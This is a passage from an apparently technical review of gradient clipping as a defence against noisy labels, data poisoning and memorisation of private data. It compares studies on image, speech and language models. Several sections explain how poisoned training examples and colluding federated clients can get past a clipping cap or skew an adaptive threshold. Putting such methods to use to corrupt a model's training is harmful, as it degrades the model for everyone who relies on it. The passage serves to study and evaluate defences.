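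Image classifiers trained on corrupted labels were much more accurate with the partially Huberised loss than with clipping. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Data set and share of labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | With batch clipping, C = 0.1 | Partially Huberised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |
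| CIFAR-100, none | 66.6% | 28.8% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 18.5% |

These runs clipped the batch gradient, which does not reduce a mislabelled example's share of that gradient, so they are poor evidence about per-example clipping. The collapse on clean CIFAR-100 suggests that very short steps left the network undertrained. The fine-tuning experiments by Gollapudi and colleagues are more relevant. In those, per-example clipping of true gradients did only slightly better than no clipping.

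### Suppressing what only one example supports

A norm cap shortens a mislabelled example's gradient but keeps its direction. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) tested a method that can also change the direction. It is based on the idea that similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce one another when summed over the batch. Suppose two examples' gradients each have two perpendicular parts of equal length, one shared and one unique to that example. In the sum, the shared part is twice as long as either unique part, and with 100 such examples it would be 100 times as long. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once, and other examples do little to reinforce the gradient from a random wrong label.

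Chatterjee shuffled some of the labels in MNIST and trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. The network learned the correctly labelled digits first but eventually fitted every label. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled examples accounted for most of the fall in the loss at first, and the mislabelled ones did so once the network had fitted the rest. A cap on gradients therefore matters most late in training, when the gradients from correctly labelled examples have shrunk. Stopping training early avoids some of the same damage without extra computation.

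The second experiment limited outliers separately for each parameter by winsorising. In a batch of 100 examples, this means sorting the 100 gradient entries for a parameter and replacing the c largest and c smallest with the nearest remaining values. If one example has an entry of 5 and the other 99 have entries of 0, winsorising with c = 1 replaces the 5 with 0, while a norm cap of 1 could leave an entry as large as 1. But if two examples had entries of 5, winsorising with c = 1 would leave both unchanged.

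When c was 2 or more, training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were still correct, so the network showed no sign of memorising the wrong ones. Larger values of c slowed overfitting further but made the training data harder to fit. With the largest values, training and test accuracy both peaked and then fell.

This is more direct evidence of protection against memorised label errors than any of the tests of a norm cap, but it comes from small networks on an easy data set. Winsorising also needs every example's gradient for every parameter, so the shortcuts for computing norms don't apply. It would also suppress whatever is distinctive about a rare but correct example. Chatterjee left open how winsorising compares with the clipping in DP-SGD.

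Later work has developed the theory more than the defence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes replacing the average gradient with a robust alternative such as the median. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reports that Piotr Zielinski, Shankar Krishnan and Chatterjee found support for the hypothesis using ResNet-18 models and ImageNet photographs. A fuller study by Chatterjee and Zielinski concluded that the link between aligned gradients and good generalisation is complicated.

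### Why poisoned examples can pass under the cap

In a poisoning attack, someone adds examples to the training data to change what the model learns. The attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy or make it misclassify particular inputs. Unlike random label errors, poisoned examples can all push in the same direction. An attacker with k examples in a batch of B can shift the average clipped gradient by up to 2kC/B, by the limit derived earlier.

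A few poisoned examples may be enough for an attack, because ordinary gradients largely cancel. For example, a batch of 100 with C = 1 might contain 95 ordinary gradients of norm 1 that point in unrelated directions in a 10,000-dimensional space, and five poisoned gradients of norm 0.8 that all point the same way. Along that direction, the ordinary gradients add up to only about 0.1 and the poisoned ones to 4. The cap does not shorten the poisoned gradients, because their norms are below C. Over many steps, they keep adding up while the ordinary ones keep cancelling. Real gradients are less random than this, and if the poison makes the model worse on ordinary data, the ordinary gradients will oppose it. The cap therefore protects least against changes that barely affect performance on ordinary data.

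Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples usually have longer gradients than clean ones, and that these point in different directions. The gap in length was widest when a trained model was learning from new data, since its gradients on clean examples were already small. When the team added a small white square to 1% of the training pictures and relabelled them, the poisoned gradients were much longer at first, but the difference shrank as the model learned the pattern. Such gradients become short enough to avoid clipping only after they have already changed the model.

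### Success rates with and without the cap

The team uses "gradient shaping" to mean any defence that reduces these differences in length and direction. They tested it with DP-SGD, including runs with no noise. In the attacks that were hardest to filter out, the attacker added correctly labelled examples, with changes too small for a person to notice, while a trained model was learning from further data. The attacker knew the model's parameters, and an attack counted as successful if the model misclassified the target after any pass through the data.

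Clipping was effective against a single poisoned example. For a logistic regression on customers' purchase records, a cap of 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a cap of 1 cut the rate to 1.3%, and the network lost 4% of its accuracy. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10, where a cap of 0.1 cut the rate from 50% to 21% but the network lost almost half its accuracy.

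Attackers who could add several examples succeeded at least 94% of the time against the purchase-records model, whatever the clipping threshold C. Lowering C from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisoned examples they needed from 1.1 to 5.4. This number rose only about fivefold for an 80-fold cut in C, probably because a cap of 8 rarely took effect and a cap of 0.1 also weakens the clean gradients that oppose the attack.

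Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, using a logistic regression classifier for distinguishing dresses from coats. The table shows results with 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

| Attack | Accuracy lost, no cap | Accuracy lost, with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 2.8% | 1.1% (C = 4) |
| Examples optimised to do damage | 17.8% | 21.7% (C = 2) |

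The stronger attack consisted of thousands of copies of three unusual images. Copies have identical gradients, which still add up after clipping, while clipping may reduce the influence of the more varied clean examples. The team considers this attack unrealistic, and removing duplicates before training should weaken it.

Protection from an earlier stage of training can persist when a model later trains without any defence. After the purchase-records model had trained with C = 4 and a very small amount of noise, a single poisoned example in later undefended training succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a model trained normally from the start. These results come from small models, and attacks designed to account for the cap could succeed more often.

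### What noise adds, and limits on clients

Noise makes it harder for several poisoned examples to act together, because the gradient at each step no longer follows their shared direction exactly. With C = 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, multiple-example attacks on the purchase-records model succeeded only 7% of the time, but the noise also cut the model's accuracy by three-quarters.

When noise is added, differential privacy also provides a formal bound. The presence of k poisoned examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε), apart from a small addition that comes from δ. Without noise there is no finite ε, so this bound doesn't exist. At ε = 0.5, a misclassification that would happen in 1% of clean training runs can happen in at most about 12% of runs with five poisoned examples. With ten, the factor is 148, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless.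 At ε = 8, it is useless even for one poisoned example. Hong and colleagues mention work by Ma and others that uses differential privacy to bound the number of poisoned examples a model can withstand, though Ma and others tested the bound only on synthetic attacks.

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a device can send the server any update, of any size. Capping each example's gradient on the device doesn't prevent this, because the server can't check that the device did it. The server must cap each client's whole update, which stops a single client from overwhelming the average. The capped updates of colluding clients can still add up, as the capped gradients of multiple poisoned examples can.

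An adaptive threshold gives colluders a second way to interfere. In the quantile method of Andrew and colleagues, each client tells the server whether its update was longer than the threshold. If a share a of the clients always says yes, a threshold meant to track the median settles at the 0.5/(1 − a) quantile of the honest updates' lengths. That is the 56th percentile if 10% of clients collude and the 71st if 30% do. If half or more collude, the threshold rises without limit.

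### Planted recordings in speech models

A model can also memorise data that nobody meant to be harmful, such as a private message or a phone number. To measure this, researchers plant artificial examples, called canaries, in the training data and later check how well the model has memorised them. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* applied this method to speech recognisers with 300 and 600 million parameters. Each canary was a synthetic voice reading seven random words, and the team inserted it between 1 and 16 times into the LibriSpeech fine-tuning data.

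At normal speed, the models transcribed canaries well whether or not the canaries were in their training data, which hid any memorisation. So the team sped the voices up to four times normal speed. A model that had not been trained on such recordings got almost every character wrong, so an accurate transcript was clear evidence of memorisation.

The measure is called exposure. The model transcribes the canary and 20,000 similar recordings that it has never heard, and the canary's rank is its position when all are sorted by error rate. Then

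exposure = log₂(20,000) − log₂(rank)

A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, and one at the top has 14.3. Without clipping, exposure rose with repetition, and canaries that appeared 16 times in the larger model's data almost always reached the maximum. Per-example clipping kept average exposure near 1 for both models at every number of repetitions.

The defence slowed training and cost some accuracy. Per-core clipping, with four examples per group, avoided most of that cost.

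| Model | Clipping | Words wrong | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | None | 4.44% | 2.50 |
| 300M | Per-example | 4.95% | 1.74 |
| 300M | Per-core | 4.57% | 2.55 |
| 600M | None | 4.00% | 2.03 |
| 600M | Per-example | 4.09% | 0.95 |
| 600M | Per-core | 3.87% | 1.96 |

Per-core clipping protected rarely repeated canaries about as well as per-example clipping, but it was weaker for those repeated most often. In a follow-up with the 600M model, Wang and colleagues found that without clipping, even canaries that appeared only once had an average exposure of 4.8, ranking them ahead of about 96% of unseen recordings. With per-core clipping at C = 2.5, exposure stayed at its lowest level for canaries inserted up to four times. The adaptive version, which uses the smallest group norm as its threshold, protected canaries less well.

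The measure may miss some memorisation. The team found that the clipped model produced empty transcripts for these canaries. Empty transcripts all have the same error rate, so the ranking can't show whether the model still gives the right words a higher probability than it would if it hadn't trained on them. A measure based on the loss would be more sensitive.

Per-core clipping lowered error rates on nearly all of the rare-word tests for three voice-search models, by about 4% on average for the first two. The evidence on rare classes might suggest the opposite effect. With clipping, the LibriSpeech model made more errors on its training data and fewer on test data, as expected if clipping reduces overfitting.

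### Repeated secrets in language models

The most detailed test on language models is *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026). It planted 800 secrets, all email addresses or phone numbers, in fine-tuning data, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. It then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output. All runs used LoRA and made three passes through the data, and the clipped runs used a per-example threshold of 1. The table gives the percentage of secrets extracted without clipping, then with it, averaged over three runs.

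| Model | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.4 → 0 | 64.4 → 2.2 | 94.7 → 38.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9 → 5.1 | 88.1 → 40.8 | 94.0 → 93.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 0 | 1.1 → 0.3 | 7.7 → 5.7 | 61.7 → 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.3 → 0.3 | 45.8 → 45.0 |

Clipping delayed extraction but did not prevent it. The cap applies to each copy separately, so a secret with 50 copies contributes 150 clipped gradients over three passes, all pointing in much the same direction. Several poisoned examples can get past clipping for the same reason. The speech study tested at most 16 copies, which may be why its results look better. VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect secrets that first appeared in fine-tuning.

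Undertraining doesn't explain the benefit. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, clipping raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.7% for LLaMA, from 54.1% to 63.9% for VaultGemma and from 74.6% to 78.3% for Gemma-3, and left Gemma-2's almost unchanged. Gemma-3's clipped runs may have learned more from all the data, which would help explain why they leaked more secrets at 50 copies.

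With the same cap and enough noise for ε = 5, the team extracted none of the secrets from any of the four models. But LLaMA's accuracy on MNLI fell to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's fell to 32.4%, about the same as guessing randomly among the three answers. The formal guarantee covers one record, so for a secret with 50 copies it weakens to ε = 250, which is too weak to be meaningful. Only experiments support the protection at 50 copies, and a stronger attack might overcome it.

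*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions mixed with patient records, some of which were repeated ten times. Lowering the clipping threshold from 1 to 0.0001 cut the share of repeated records that the model closely reproduced from 42% to 9%, while accuracy on medical questions rose slightly, from 52.0% to 53.6%. The study probably used batch clipping rather than per-example clipping, since 1 is the usual default threshold for batch clipping.

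The optimiser may explain much of this. AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by its recent size plus a constant of 10⁻⁸, which is normally too small to matter. The LoRA adapters had about 25 million parameters, so a gradient of length 0.0001 has entries of only about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the constant shortens a typical step by roughly a third. At a threshold of 0.00001, where both memorisation and accuracy fell, it shortens the step by more than four-fifths. A lower learning rate might have had a similar effect.

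### Why the cap alone gives no privacy guarantee

A clipped gradient still contains detailed information about its example. In a linear layer with one position per example, every row of the gradient is a multiple of the layer's input, and clipping multiplies all the rows by the same number. In the first layer, that input is the example itself. Someone who knows the other examples in a batch can subtract their contributions from the update and recover the remaining example up to its scale. Lowering the clipping threshold C shrinks the example's contribution, but without added noise, only rounding obscures it.

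Clipping without noise does not satisfy differential privacy. Suppose training uses the same batches and random settings on two data sets that differ by one example. Without noise, the extra example usually leads to a final model that training on the other data set could never produce. The probability of that model is positive in one case and zero in the other, so no factor e^ε can bound one by the other, however large ε is. Drawing batches at random does not help much, because the parameter δ would have to cover the chance that training uses the example at all, which is close to 1 in a normal run. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the protection from clipping alone as empirical.

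Tests with canaries can reveal memorisation but can't rule it out, because they cover only the attacks and data researchers tried. Researchers extracted none of the secrets from the clipped LLaMA model when the training data contained five copies of each, but all of them when it contained fifty. A test that stopped at five copies would have made the defence look complete.
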